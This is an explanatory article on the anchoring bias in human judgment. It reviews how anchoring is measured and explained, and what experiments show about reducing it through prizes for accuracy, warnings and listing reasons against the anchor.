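# Reducing the anchoring effect: incentives, warnings and considering the opposite

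## How anchoring is measured and explained

The anchoring effect is the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have just considered, called the anchor. People tend to guess higher after considering a high number than after considering a low one, even when the number plainly has nothing to do with the answer. Psychologists have studied the effect for half a century, in quizzes, house valuations, negotiations and courtrooms. They have devoted a good part of that work to trying to get rid of it, chiefly by paying people for accuracy, warning them, or having them list reasons why the anchor is wrong.

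Most later experiments copy one that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974. They asked people what percentage of the members of the United Nations were African countries. The experimenters first spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Each participant said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, and then gave an estimate by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25 per cent when the number was 10 and 45 per cent when it was 65, even though the spin gave no information about the United Nations.

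Whether twenty points is a lot depends on how far apart the anchors were. The anchoring index takes care of this by dividing the gap between the two groups' mean estimates by the gap between the two anchors. Tversky and Kahneman reported medians, which will do as well here:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 means the anchor has no effect, and an index of 1 means estimates move one for one with the anchor. For this question, the index was a little over one third.

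The index also allows comparisons between different tasks. In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe an experiment on trial judges with more than fifteen years' experience on average. A computer science student in the role of prosecutor demanded a sentence of either 34 or 12 months. Judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer for the same crime. Dividing 8 by the 22-month gap between the demands gives an index of about 0.36, the same as for the wheel. The match is a coincidence, but the result suggests that experience had not made the judges immune.

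An experimenter can lower the index by picking absurd anchors. If the question asks for a percentage, a high anchor of 1,000 per cent would make the denominator enormous, while estimates could not go above 100. To avoid this, Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), first put their questions to a calibration group that saw no anchors. They then set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers, so that "high" and "low" meant the same thing on every question and they could pool questions in different units. Another common measure divides the gap between the groups by the standard deviation of individual answers. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis, puts the average gap at 0.825 standard deviations.

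These are all measures of groups. A person who has seen one anchor and given one answer shows no gap, and attempts to score individuals over several questions have produced unreliable results. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024) reached this conclusion in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, using more than 50,000 anchored estimates.

Laboratory experimenters usually stress that they picked the anchor at random, as with the wheel, so that participants have no reason to take it as a hint. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale instead gave estate agents a ten-page booklet about a house, with a listing price either above or below its appraised value, and the agents' valuations followed the listing price. But a listing price is some evidence of what a house is worth, and Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) point out in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* that it is no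 surprise that people use it.

### Two accounts of the pull

Two explanations of anchoring have dominated the field, and they point to different remedies. To illustrate both, suppose someone is asked whether the average price of a German car is above or below 40,000 marks (Germany's currency before the euro), and then has to estimate that price.

On the insufficient adjustment account, she starts at 40,000 and asks herself whether that is reasonable. It seems too high, so she tries 38,000, then 36,000, then 34,000. If anything between 26,000 and 34,000 looks reasonable to her, she stops at 34,000, the top of that range. A second person with the same knowledge and beliefs about cars, who starts from 20,000, adjusts upward and stops at 26,000. Their estimates are 8,000 marks apart on anchors 20,000 apart, an index of 0.4. Epley and Gilovich (2006), in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*,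 trace the error to this rule of stopping at the first plausible value.

Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, turned the story into a formula. Each step has a fixed size, which they call its strength. There is a pause between steps, and the person takes only a limited number of them. Until the steps run out, the distance covered by time *t* is

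adjustment(*t*) = ⌊*t* / pause⌋ × strength

where the half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number of steps. After that the adjustment stays at number × strength. With three steps of 2,000 marks, one a second, the person who began at 40,000 has reached 36,000 after two seconds and rests at 34,000 from the third second on.

It follows that people should stay closer to the anchor when they are hurried and move further from it when something makes them work harder. If our estimator can win money for a good answer, she may accept only values between 28,000 and 32,000. Starting from 40,000, she now continues down to 32,000, while her counterpart continues up to 28,000. This halves both the gap between their answers and the index. Contrary to the first prediction, however, Röseler and colleagues found no effect of time limits in four studies with 898 participants.

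An older objection concerns anchors that look reasonable from the start. If 33,000 marks seems a fair price to her, she has no reason to move away from it. Yet believable anchors also shift estimates, as the listing prices did. In *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), Strack and Mussweiler proposed a different mechanism for such cases, called selective accessibility.

In this explanation, the bias arises during the first question. To decide whether the average price of a car is above or below 40,000 marks, the estimator considers the possibility that it is 40,000 and searches her memory for facts that would fit, such as the prices of Mercedes and BMWs. Those cars then come to mind most easily when she makes her own estimate, so it comes out high. Someone asked about 20,000 marks thinks of Volkswagens instead. Both make a sensible estimate from a lopsided sample of what they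 know, without adjusting from the anchor.

Strack and Mussweiler's first experiment tested this explanation against a simpler one, that a number just lingers in the mind and gets reused. They asked 32 students whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres, or than 25 metres, and then asked either how tall or how wide it was. Some students got matching questions about Cologne cathedral. A lingering number should affect width estimates as much as height estimates, whereas facts about height are little use for judging width. The high-anchor and low-anchor groups differed by 1.75 standard deviations when both questions concerned the same dimension, but by only 0.24 when the dimension changed.

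That striking difference came from about eight people per condition. Mussweiler and Strack later used the car prices to look for the lopsided facts directly. After considering 40,000 marks, participants were quicker to recognise words connected with expensive cars, and after 20,000, words connected with cheap ones. But FORRT's *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat that work, which failed. Röseler and colleagues regard the whole account as falsified.

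If selective accessibility is even partly right, effort alone is a poor remedy. However long the estimator thinks about Mercedes and BMWs, her estimate will stay high. A remedy has to bring different facts to mind, for instance by asking her why 40,000 marks might be far too much. This is the reasoning behind "consider the opposite", the technique of listing reasons against the anchor before giving an estimate.

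Both accounts can be true. Wilson and colleagues divide anchoring into stages in which a person takes the anchor as a possible answer, retrieves what she knows about the target, and then combines or adjusts. Selective accessibility concerns the retrieval and insufficient adjustment concerns the last stage, so the same person could gather one-sided facts and also stop adjusting too soon. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson, in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* (2010), also argue that evidence for one process is not evidence against the other.

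For some years, though, many researchers reconciled the accounts by assigning each a different kind of anchor. The wheel's 65 and the 40,000 marks are provided anchors, because someone else supplied them. A self-generated anchor is one that people think of themselves and know from the start is wrong. For example, an American may not know when George Washington became president (1789), but she knows that the Declaration of Independence dates from 1776 and that he took office later, so she starts from 1776 and works upwards. Similarly, people guessing the freezing point of vodka start from that of water.

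Epley and Gilovich (2001), in *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic*, argued that people adjust only from anchors of this second kind. When their participants described how they had reached an answer, they mentioned adjusting only from self-generated anchors. In two further experiments, some participants nodded while they answered and others shook their heads, on the theory that nodding makes people readier to accept a value. Those who nodded stayed closer to the anchor, but only when it was self-generated. A follow-up, *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004), compared such estimates with the true answers and found that the adjustments tended to fall short. On this view, a prize for accuracy should help people who start from a self-generated anchor, such as 1776, but not people who are given one, such as a number on a wheel.

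Simmons and colleagues draw the distinction differently, arguing that it matters whether people know which direction to adjust. Anyone who starts from 1776 knows the answer is later. Someone guessing the number of hairs on a buffalo after considering 500,000 doesn't know whether to go up or down. She might say 520,000, and if she thinks harder, she might well worry that she went too far or in the wrong direction, and move back towards the anchor. If Simmons and colleagues are right, extra effort can fail to shrink the anchoring effect even though people do adjust, so finding that prizes don't reduce anchoring is weaker evidence about the mechanism than it seems.

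### How to test a remedy

A proper test of a remedy needs at least four groups. Two consider a high anchor and two a low one, and one group in each pair gets the remedy. The experimenter then checks whether the gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor estimates is smaller with the remedy than without it. Statisticians call such a difference an interaction, meaning that the size of one effect, here the anchor's, depends on whether something else is present. The Brandenburg Gate study had the same design, but tested a change of dimension instead of a remedy.

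Hypothetical results show why this is the minimum needed. The anchors are again 20,000 and 40,000 marks, and the true average price is 30,000.

| | Mean estimate, low anchor | Mean estimate, high anchor | Gap | Index | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 26,000 | 34,000 | 8,000 | 0.4 | 4,000 |
| Remedy A | 23,000 | 31,000 | 8,000 | 0.4 | 4,000 |
| Remedy B | 22,000 | 24,000 | 2,000 | 0.1 | 7,000 |
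| Remedy C | 29,000 | 31,000 | 2,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 |

Remedy A lowers every estimate by 3,000 marks, so the gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups stays the same and anchoring is not reduced. But an experimenter who had run only the high-anchor groups would have seen the mean fall from 34,000 to 31,000, almost exactly the right answer, and concluded that the remedy worked. The low-anchor groups reveal the mistake, because the same remedy pushed their estimates further from the truth.

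Adding a group with no anchor shows whether the remedy alone moves estimates. Wilson and colleagues created such a group by presenting one study as a quiz show. Participants drew a slip of paper from a bag, and the slip either had the number 1,930 on it or excused them from the round.

Remedy B nearly eliminates the anchoring effect but makes people's estimates less accurate. The two groups now give similar estimates, and both are far too low. This could happen if the remedy itself suggested a low figure, which then acted as a new anchor. Only Remedy C both reduces the anchoring effect and improves accuracy. The index does not distinguish B from C, so anyone who cares about accuracy also has to measure error, using questions with known answers. That error should be calculated from individual answers. The table uses group means for simplicity, but a group mean can be exactly right even when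 half the members guess far too high and the other half far too low.

Tests of a remedy also have to use the same anchors with and without it. In *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, more extreme anchors produced larger effects. A remedy tested with milder anchors than the control condition would therefore seem more effective than it was.

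Detecting that a remedy halves the anchoring effect takes about 16 times as many participants as detecting the effect itself. Suppose the ordinary gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups is 0.825 standard deviations and each person answers one question. An experimenter then needs about 46 people, split between the two groups, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5 per cent threshold. If a remedy halves the gap, the difference to be detected is half as big, which quadruples the number of people needed per group. A difference between two gaps also has twice the variance of a single gap, which doubles the number per group again. The study needs four groups instead of two, which brings the total to about 740 people. Fewer are needed if everyone answers several questions, but a one-question study with 100 participants would have about an 80 per cent chance of missing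 a remedy that halves the effect.

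## Why prizes and warnings rarely remove the effect

Offering people money for accuracy mostly doesn't reduce anchoring, though it should if anchoring happens because people stop adjusting too soon. Simmons and colleagues trace the failures back to Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 paper, and they quote a 2002 review in which Chapman and Johnson concluded that incentives "reduce anchoring very little if at all". The one exception they mention, from 1989, was only marginally significant.

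Wilson and colleagues ran a typical test on a social psychology class at the University of Virginia. The students estimated how many physicians and surgeons the local phone book listed. Half of them first got a sticky note with a number on it and judged whether the true figure was higher or lower. The researchers told everyone that whoever answered one of the questions most accurately would win dinner for two at a local restaurant. For some students this was the physician question, and for the rest it was a later question about how many varieties of rice the world grows.

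Among the 58 students who had said they knew little about the subject, the number on the note raised estimates whether or not they were competing for the dinner, and there was no sign that the prize weakened the effect. The prize itself raised estimates with or without a note, much as Remedy A in the table above lowered them across the board. It also changed how immune students felt. Those competing on the physicians question thought the note had influenced them less than it influenced others, while those competing on the rice question thought it had influenced them more.

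A study of 58 people is far too small to rule out that the prize halved the anchoring effect, and a small chance of a free dinner is a weak incentive. The study is better evidence that a modest prize doesn't eliminate anchoring than that it has no effect.

### Telling people about the bias

Wilson and colleagues then asked another 408 students the physicians question, without offering a prize. One group saw no anchor. The other eight groups copied down an ID number, which served as the anchor. Seven of those eight also got a written forewarning that numbers in people's heads can influence their later answers, with a request not to let this happen.

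The seven warnings differed in content and timing. The vaguest did not say which way estimates would shift. Others correctly said that large numbers push later estimates up, and the most specific of these identified the ID number as the likely cause. One deliberately false warning said that large numbers push estimates down. Some students read the specific warning before they got the ID number, some after copying the number, and some after comparing it with the number of physicians. The last group read the warning only after writing down an estimate, which they could then change.

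| Group | Mean estimate |
|---|---|
| No anchor | 219 |
| Told that large numbers raise estimates | 487 |
| Told the same, with the ID number named | 539 |
| Told the same as the previous group, but after copying the number | 501 |
| Told, falsely, that large numbers lower estimates | 641 |
| Last group, before reading the warning | 745 |

All eight anchored groups, warned or not, ended with significantly higher estimates than the group with no anchor. The warnings did affect the students' answers, though. Those who read the false one gave higher estimates than those who read a correct one before making the comparison, so a warning that gets the direction wrong can make the bias worse. The last group significantly lowered its average from 745 after learning about anchoring. Some students may have lowered their estimates partly to please the experimenters, although the answers were anonymous.

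People adjusted their estimates in the direction the warning implied, but not nearly far enough. Even the correct warnings in the table left estimates at more than twice the unanchored figure. It is harder to say how much the warnings helped, because with about 45 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a one-third reduction in the anchoring effect.

Wilson and Brekke had offered an explanation for this kind of failure in 1994. They argued that people can correct a biased judgment only if they are aware of the bias, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their answer to undo it. The dinner gave students a reason to correct their estimates, and the better warnings described the bias and its direction. But students still had to guess how much to correct, because they didn't know how far the ID number had moved their own estimates. It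 is hard to see how they could have known without being shown what they would have guessed otherwise.

The students probably guessed low because they didn't think the number affected them much. They rated its influence on other people higher than its influence on themselves. Students who were warned late gave the highest ratings for other people, but no version of the warning changed how much students thought the number influenced them. Those who reported that it had no effect on them still gave an average estimate of 365, compared with 219 for students who never saw a number.

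People sometimes correct too much rather than too little. In priming experiments, exposure to a word for a personality trait affects a later impression of somebody. When experimenters remind participants of the earlier words, participants can end up biased the other way. Wilson and colleagues speculate that people readily believe words have affected their impressions, but can't believe that an arbitrary number would affect an unrelated estimate.

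### Anchors that people choose themselves

Epley and Gilovich believed that people adjust only from self-generated anchors, so they thought earlier researchers had been trying these remedies on the wrong kind of anchor. They tested this in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* (2005), with one experiment on payment for accuracy and one on forewarning. Both remedies increased adjustment from self-generated anchors but made no difference with provided ones.

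The warning experiment was small, with 48 people in a large Boston-area train station each answering six questions of each kind. Smith and Norris (2019), in *Forewarning Does Not Increase Adjustment From Self-Generated Anchors*, put the same questions to 207 students online, 195 students in a laboratory and 197 local residents in person, about twelve times as many people in all. Their warning described an estate agent who starts from the price of the last house she assessed and so misjudges the next one. They then plainly asked participants not to anchor too much on the first information that came to mind, and to adjust their estimates.

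In one of the three samples, warned participants adjusted slightly further from self-generated anchors; in another the warning made no difference, and in the third warned participants adjusted less. The samples differed by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.001), though there is no obvious reason why the same warning should help one group and hinder another. Across all three, the warning accounted for about 0.6 per cent of the variation in adjustment, which was not statistically significant. A single sample of 48 could easily have shown a benefit.

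Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024), in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, reached the same conclusion after three replications with 657 people in total. They tested forewarning, cognitive load (having something else to keep in mind while answering) and need for cognition (how much a person enjoys hard thinking). None of these changed the size of the anchoring effect, for either kind of anchor. Only some of the 657 people's data are relevant to warnings. *Results Report* (Röseler, Bögler and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier failed replication by largely the same team. It probably overlaps with the 2024 paper, so it shouldn't count as a separate failure.

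Two separate teams have now looked for the warning effect and not found it. Neither retested payment, so that half of Epley and Gilovich's result still stands, though researchers disagree about what it means.

### Knowing which way to adjust

Simmons and colleagues attribute the difference to whether people know which way to adjust, as those who start from 1776 do. They first asked participants whether they thought they had adjusted too little. In one study, 198 students estimated the average high temperature in Miami in August. When the anchor was 10 degrees Fahrenheit, which is obviously too low, 60 per cent thought they had stopped too close to it. When the anchor was 86 degrees, only 41 per cent thought so. Paying people is unlikely to move them further from an anchor if they suspect they have already gone too far.

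In the main test, 249 students answered ten general-knowledge questions. One asked for the length of the Mississippi, with an anchor of either 1,200 or 3,500 miles (the researchers used 2,320 as the correct answer). Some students had to say whether the river was longer or shorter than the anchor, as in most anchoring experiments. Others read a statement telling them which it was. Within each group, some students could win $100 for the most accurate set of estimates.

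The prize made no difference to students who had to work out the direction for themselves. Among those who knew it, the anchoring index was lower with the prize on all ten questions. The evidence that the prize helped the second group more than the first is weaker. This interaction fell just inside the usual 5 per cent significance threshold when Simmons and colleagues measured how far estimates lay from the anchor, and just outside it when they used the index.

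Knowing the direction helped a good deal even without a prize. Averaged over students with and without a prize, the index was 0.51 for those who had to guess the direction and 0.32 for those who knew it. Part of this difference is unsurprising, because knowing that the Mississippi is longer than 1,200 miles stops people from answering 1,000. The finding also has limited practical value, because outside the laboratory, anyone who could supply that fact would usually have a fair idea of the answer already.

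When an anchor is absurd, though, people can tell which way to adjust. In an online survey, Simmons and colleagues asked 127 students eight questions, such as when the television comedy *Seinfeld* first aired (1989), after they had considered either a plausible anchor (1995) or an implausible one (2005). Once the students had answered all eight, they learned that accurate answers would improve their chances of winning a $50 gift certificate, and they were allowed to revise. Their estimates moved 0.26 standard deviations further from the implausible anchors. They didn't move away from the plausible anchors, and if anything moved 0.07 standard deviations closer.

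All of these students revised their estimates with a prize on offer, so the second look itself may have caused some of the adjustment. Simmons and colleagues therefore ran another version with 57 students, offering the incentive to only some of them, and again it increased adjustment only from implausible anchors. They report that the effect depends on direction in the same way for self-generated anchors. This would explain, without assuming two kinds of anchoring, why payment worked for Epley and Gilovich. However, it is discouraging for anyone hoping to use prizes, because the anchors that cause trouble in practice, such as a listing price or a prosecutor's demand, are usually plausible.

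Simmons and colleagues still assume that people who know which direction to adjust and try harder will end up further from the anchor. The time-limit experiments by Röseler and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers from anchors of half or double the true length, with a hint about which side of the anchor the truth was on. A two-minute limit cut the median time spent from 266 seconds to 124. Estimates from high anchors exceeded those from low anchors by 1,629 kilometres with the limit and by 1,507 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another experiment, 368 people had either seven seconds per question or as long as they liked, and again the anchoring effect was about the same.

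The other two experiments are weaker evidence. Röseler and colleagues had people click on a line or choose between two numbers so that they could answer very quickly, but the ordinary anchoring effect disappeared with those formats, so there was no effect for time pressure to strengthen. None of the four experiments rewarded accuracy, so people with plenty of time may not have used it to think harder.

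Röseler and colleagues conclude that people do not move steadily away from the anchor, and suggest that they instead step away, decide they have gone too far and step back. If so, more time or effort would lead to more steps, but not necessarily to an estimate further from the anchor. Simmons and colleagues describe something similar in people who are unsure which way to adjust, but Röseler and colleagues suspect that it happens even when people have been told which way.

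### A month's income

Dinner for two and a $50 gift certificate are small stakes, and economists have long suspected that people would reason better if more money depended on it. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Cognitive Biases*. They recruited 1,236 students in Nairobi, where a research budget goes further, and gave each of them problems designed to reveal two of four well-known biases (anchoring was one of the four). The first set was unpaid. For the second, a correct answer could earn either 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000, slightly more than the median student's monthly income. Two-thirds of the students later recalled the amount exactly.

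The large bonus did make students work harder, judging by the time they spent. Averaged over all the tasks, they took 39 per cent longer on a question than students offered the small bonus. The increase was smallest on the anchoring task, at 24 per cent, from about 98 seconds to 121.

Enke and colleagues used students' phone numbers to make the anchors transparently random. Students whose number ended in 0 to 4 entered the first two digits of their birth year, which gave them an anchor of 19 or 20. The rest entered 100 minus those digits, which gave them an anchor of 80 or 81. Students then judged whether a quantity, such as the number of minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, was more or less than their anchor, and gave an estimate between 0 and 100.

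Each extra point on the anchor raised the estimate by 0.49 points with the small bonus and 0.51 points with the large one. Because the anchors fell into two tight clusters, these slopes are in effect anchoring indices. Unpaid students had almost the same slope, but that comparison wasn't randomised because they always answered before anyone mentioned a bonus.

Unlike the dinner experiment, this one was large enough for the lack of an effect to be informative. Going by the standard error, the largest reduction compatible with the data is about 0.14, which would have brought the index down to 0.35, so a month's income did not halve the anchoring effect. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 experimental economists and Harvard students for predictions. On average they expected performance to improve by about a quarter between the small bonus and the large one, and anchoring was among the tasks they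 misjudged most.

Incentives might still reduce anchoring under other conditions. Students earned the full bonus if their estimate was within two of the right answer, and nothing otherwise. A student with no idea how far away Jupiter is might reasonably think her chances were poor whatever she wrote, and so have little reason to move from 60 to 50. Few students could have been sure whether to adjust up or down from 20 or 80. Simmons and colleagues would expect money to fail in that situation. They would expect it to work when people know which way to adjust, but Enke and colleagues did not test that case.

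The large bonus clearly helped on only one task, a pair of trick questions, where the share of correct answers rose by about ten percentage points. In one of the questions, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5. Enke and colleagues think effort helps here because the tempting answer is easy to disprove. If the ball cost 10, the bat would cost 110 and the total would be 120. They suggest that other problems require looking at the question differently, which effort alone doesn't easily make people do. A student who spends another 24 seconds on the question about light and Jupiter has no such sum to check her estimate against.

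## What listing reasons against the anchor achieves

Asking people why an anchor is wrong gives them a specific way to use their extra effort. Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, tried this with 172 students in Chicago in the spring of 1993. The students were asked how likely the United States was to send troops to the former Yugoslavia for military action within a year. They first compared the probability with an anchor of 30 or 70 per cent. Some then wrote a reason against the anchor, so those given 70 explained why troops would not go, and those given 30 explained why they would. Others wrote a reason that agreed with the anchor, and the rest went straight to their estimates.

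Students who gave no reason put the probability at an average of 53.5 per cent after the high anchor and 29.5 per cent after the low one, an anchoring index of 0.60. Among students who argued against the anchor, the averages were 41.5 and 35.3 per cent, an index of about 0.15. This remaining gap wasn't statistically significant, though some effect may persist. Students who gave reasons that agreed with the anchor had an index of 0.43, which was not reliably different from that of students who gave no reason.

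Chapman and Johnson had predicted this from an account much like selective accessibility. A student who has just considered 70 per cent is already thinking of reasons why troops might go, so asking her for one adds nothing, but asking why they might stay at home makes her think of something new.

The same pattern appeared with anchors that were plainly uninformative. In 1996, Chapman and Johnson had 234 students treat the last two digits of their social security number as the probability that a Republican would win that year's presidential election. Each extra point on the anchor raised estimates by 0.31 points among students who gave no reason, 0.27 among those whose reason agreed with the anchor, and 0.11 among those whose reason opposed it.

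In both experiments the researchers dropped students who failed to write a usable reason. The no-reason groups had no such exclusion, so the students who remained in the other groups may have been more diligent or better informed. The main comparison in the Yugoslavia experiment was only just significant, so even a slight imbalance of this kind could matter.

In another of their experiments, twenty-four students said how much rent they would pay for various flats, after comparing each with a very good or a very bad one. Students who first had to name the feature on which the two flats differed most were about three-quarters less affected by the comparison flat than students who named a middling feature. Software recorded which descriptions they opened and for how long. Students normally looked longest at what the two flats had in common, but those who had to name the biggest difference looked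 longest at the differences, partly because the task required it.

### An old Opel

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested the technique on people who judge prices for a living. An experimenter drove a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to garages and car dealers. He said his girlfriend had dented it and he wasn't sure it was worth repairing. He then said he had thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks, or in other cases 5,000, and asked whether that was too high or too low.

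He then told half of the 60 experts that a friend thought the figure was too high (or too low, if he had said 2,800), and asked them for reasons against the figure. Finally, he asked every expert what the car was worth. All of them had more than five years' experience, and they had the car in front of them the whole time.

Experts who gave no arguments valued the car at 3,563 marks on average after the high anchor and 2,520 after the low one. With arguments, the means were 3,130 and 2,783. The anchors were 2,200 marks apart, so the indices are

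without arguments: (3,563 − 2,520) / 2,200 = 1,043 / 2,200 ≈ 0.47

with arguments: (3,130 − 2,783) / 2,200 = 347 / 2,200 ≈ 0.16

The gap shrank by two-thirds, but each of the four means comes from only 15 people. Based on the standard errors implied by the reported tests, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 20 marks, which is almost nothing, to over 1,300, which is more than the whole effect. The remaining gap of 347 marks was marginally significant on a one-sided test. The data are therefore consistent with listing reasons against the anchor either eliminating the anchoring effect or leaving much of it in place.

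It is also unclear whether the valuations became more accurate. An independent expert had said the car would fetch 3,300 marks from a dealer and cost 4,500 to buy from one. The arguments brought both groups' means closer to 3,300 but moved the high-anchor group's mean further from 4,500.

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer worried that politeness might explain the result. A mechanic may not want to tell a potential customer that his car is worth far less than he thinks, and a request for arguments gives him permission to say so. They answer this concern with two findings from the experiment. First, the low-anchor estimates moved as well, and politeness would not keep a mechanic from giving a higher value. Second, experts who produced more arguments against 5,000 marks tended to give lower estimates, although all of them were under the same social pressure.

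Neither reply is very strong. The rise in the low-anchor group was 263 marks, about one standard error. The correlation between arguments and estimates is based on 15 people and was only marginally significant, and there was no reliable correlation among experts given the low anchor. The researchers attributed this to how few arguments those experts found, an average of 1.33 compared with 2.67 against the high anchor. The low anchor was close to what most of them thought the car was worth, so they had little to say against it.

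A bigger problem is that the experts who gave arguments had also heard that the friend thought the figure was too high or too low. Simmons and colleagues found that knowing which way to adjust can reduce anchoring even when people list no reasons, so some of the improvement in the garages could have come from the friend's opinion.

### Arguments that work whatever the anchor

The second experiment by Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer is better at ruling out politeness as an explanation, because the researchers told participants that a device like a wheel of fortune had picked the anchors. They also varied the arguments separately from the anchors, which reveals something about the remedy that the first experiment, in the garages, could not. There, experts with a high anchor always argued for a lower price and experts with a low anchor for a higher one.

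They asked 31 students how likely it was that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next German election, and that the opposition politician Oskar Lafontaine would be a candidate in it. Each student had an anchor of 80 per cent for one question and 20 per cent for the other. One group listed three arguments that these things would happen, another listed three arguments that they would not, and a third listed none. The table gives mean estimates in standard deviations above or below each question's average.

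| Arguments listed | High anchor | Low anchor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | −0.39 | 0.76 |
| That it would happen | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| That it would not happen | −0.26 | −0.67 | 0.41 |

Whether the anchor was high or low, arguments that something would happen raised estimates by about half a standard deviation, and arguments that it would not happen lowered them. In each argument condition, the high anchor still produced higher estimates than the low one, and the size of this gap did not differ significantly between conditions.

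Considering the opposite means combining the high anchor with arguments against (−0.26) and the low anchor with arguments for (0.12). The gap is then −0.38, so students who had considered 80 per cent gave lower estimates than those who had considered 20. Adding the average effects of the anchors and the arguments predicts nearly the same gap. Across the whole table, the anchors moved estimates apart by 0.65 and the arguments by 0.97, and 0.65 − 0.97 = −0.32.

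On this reading, the anchor still has its effect, but listing reasons against it shifts estimates in the other direction, and the two effects may happen to cancel. Three arguments about Kohl seem to have more than offset the anchor, while the car experts' arguments about the Opel, an average of two each, did not fully offset it. With ten or eleven students per row, though, both the reversal and the similarity of the gaps could be due to chance.

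Chapman and Johnson's results don't fit the additive pattern. If the effect of reasons simply added to that of the anchor, a reason that agrees with the anchor should widen the gap, but in their experiments it never did. This may be because they asked for only one reason, which students with that anchor probably had in mind already. Giving three would probably require thinking of something new. This explanation is still a guess, because no experiment has yet compared one reason with three while also varying which side the reasons support.

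Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer see a practical advantage in considering the opposite over the direct correction that Wilson and Brekke had analysed, because people don't need to know how far the anchor has moved them, or even in which direction. Their own data make this doubtful. If listing arguments shifts an estimate by an amount that doesn't depend on the anchor's effect, somebody still has to decide how many arguments to ask for, and the right number depends on how strong the anchor was. In the garages, the experimenter also supplied the direction. Mussweiler and his colleagues do warn that considering the opposite can spoil an accurate judgment if people use it against an influence that doesn't exist. A valuer who has ignored the seller's asking price, but lists three reasons why it is too high, may settle on a figure that is too low.

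### A larger test

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of either experiment from 2000. The closest study with an adequate sample is *Designing to Debias* (Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues, 2020), a survey experiment that gave 1,221 public-sector managers and employees in the United Kingdom two imaginary tasks. In the first, they set a maximum number of days for staff to answer emails from citizens, after considering whether it should be more or less than an anchor of either 2 or 90 days. In the second, they rated a subordinate's performance out of 100, knowing that they had given her either 51 or 91 the year before. Half of the participants first had to type two reasons why the anchor might be too low or too high.

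| Task | Anchors | Means, no reasons | Means, two reasons | Index, no reasons | Index, two reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days to answer emails | 2 and 90 | 3.7 and 23.7 | 5.2 and 19.0 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Performance rating | 51 and 91 | 69.7 and 88.2 | 71.7 and 81.6 | 0.46 | 0.25 |

Listing reasons against the anchor shrank the gap by about 31 per cent in the email task and 47 per cent in the rating task. With around 300 people in each group, both reductions are far larger than chance would produce. They are well short of the two-thirds reduction in the small early garage study, as one would expect if that study had overestimated the effect by chance.

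Nagtegaal and colleagues report the shifts in standard deviations, which gives a different impression of where the remedy worked best. In the email task the shift was 0.43 (a day and a half) from the low anchor and 0.26 (almost five days) from the high one. Nearly everyone who had considered 2 days gave a short deadline, so a small change is large relative to the spread of their answers. In the rating task the shifts were 0.23 from the low anchor and 0.76 from the high one.

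The researchers settled on two reasons after trying three on a handful of academics and public employees, who found the first two easy and then slowed down. They also knew of earlier research on hindsight bias, the tendency to feel afterwards that one knew the outcome all along, in which listing two reasons had helped but listing ten had not. A person who struggles to find a tenth objection may decide that the original figure is about right.

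About 31 per cent of the participants were managers, and their results differed from those of employees. Listing two reasons against a 90-day deadline lowered employees' answers from 25.8 days to 19.5, but managers' only from 18.8 to 18.0. British freedom of information law gives most public bodies 20 days to answer requests, and Nagtegaal and colleagues suggest that managers may already have had such a limit in mind. In the rating task, listing reasons against the low anchor raised managers' ratings by 3.2 points and employees' by 1.4. Only the managers' rise was statistically significant, but the two rises are too close together to show that the groups differ. The researchers had not planned these comparisons and advise caution about them.

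Neither task has a right answer, so the experiment can't show that people judged better. Last year's rating may even be worth following, since somebody who did well last year probably did reasonably well this year too. Asking why 90 days might be too long also hinted, again, that the answer should be lower, and no group got this hint without having to list reasons.

### If selective accessibility is wrong

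Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer designed the remedy to counteract selective accessibility, but five later experiments found no evidence for that account of anchoring. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) reported them in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory of anchoring*. Four used a test that earlier researchers had used to support the account, and the fifth used a different method.

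Štěpán Bahník looked for the lopsided facts more directly in *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* (2021). He had people compare a category with an anchor and then name an example from it. If the account were right, people who had considered a high price for a car should name expensive cars. The examples did not lean towards the anchor, but people who named examples with high values also tended to give high estimates.

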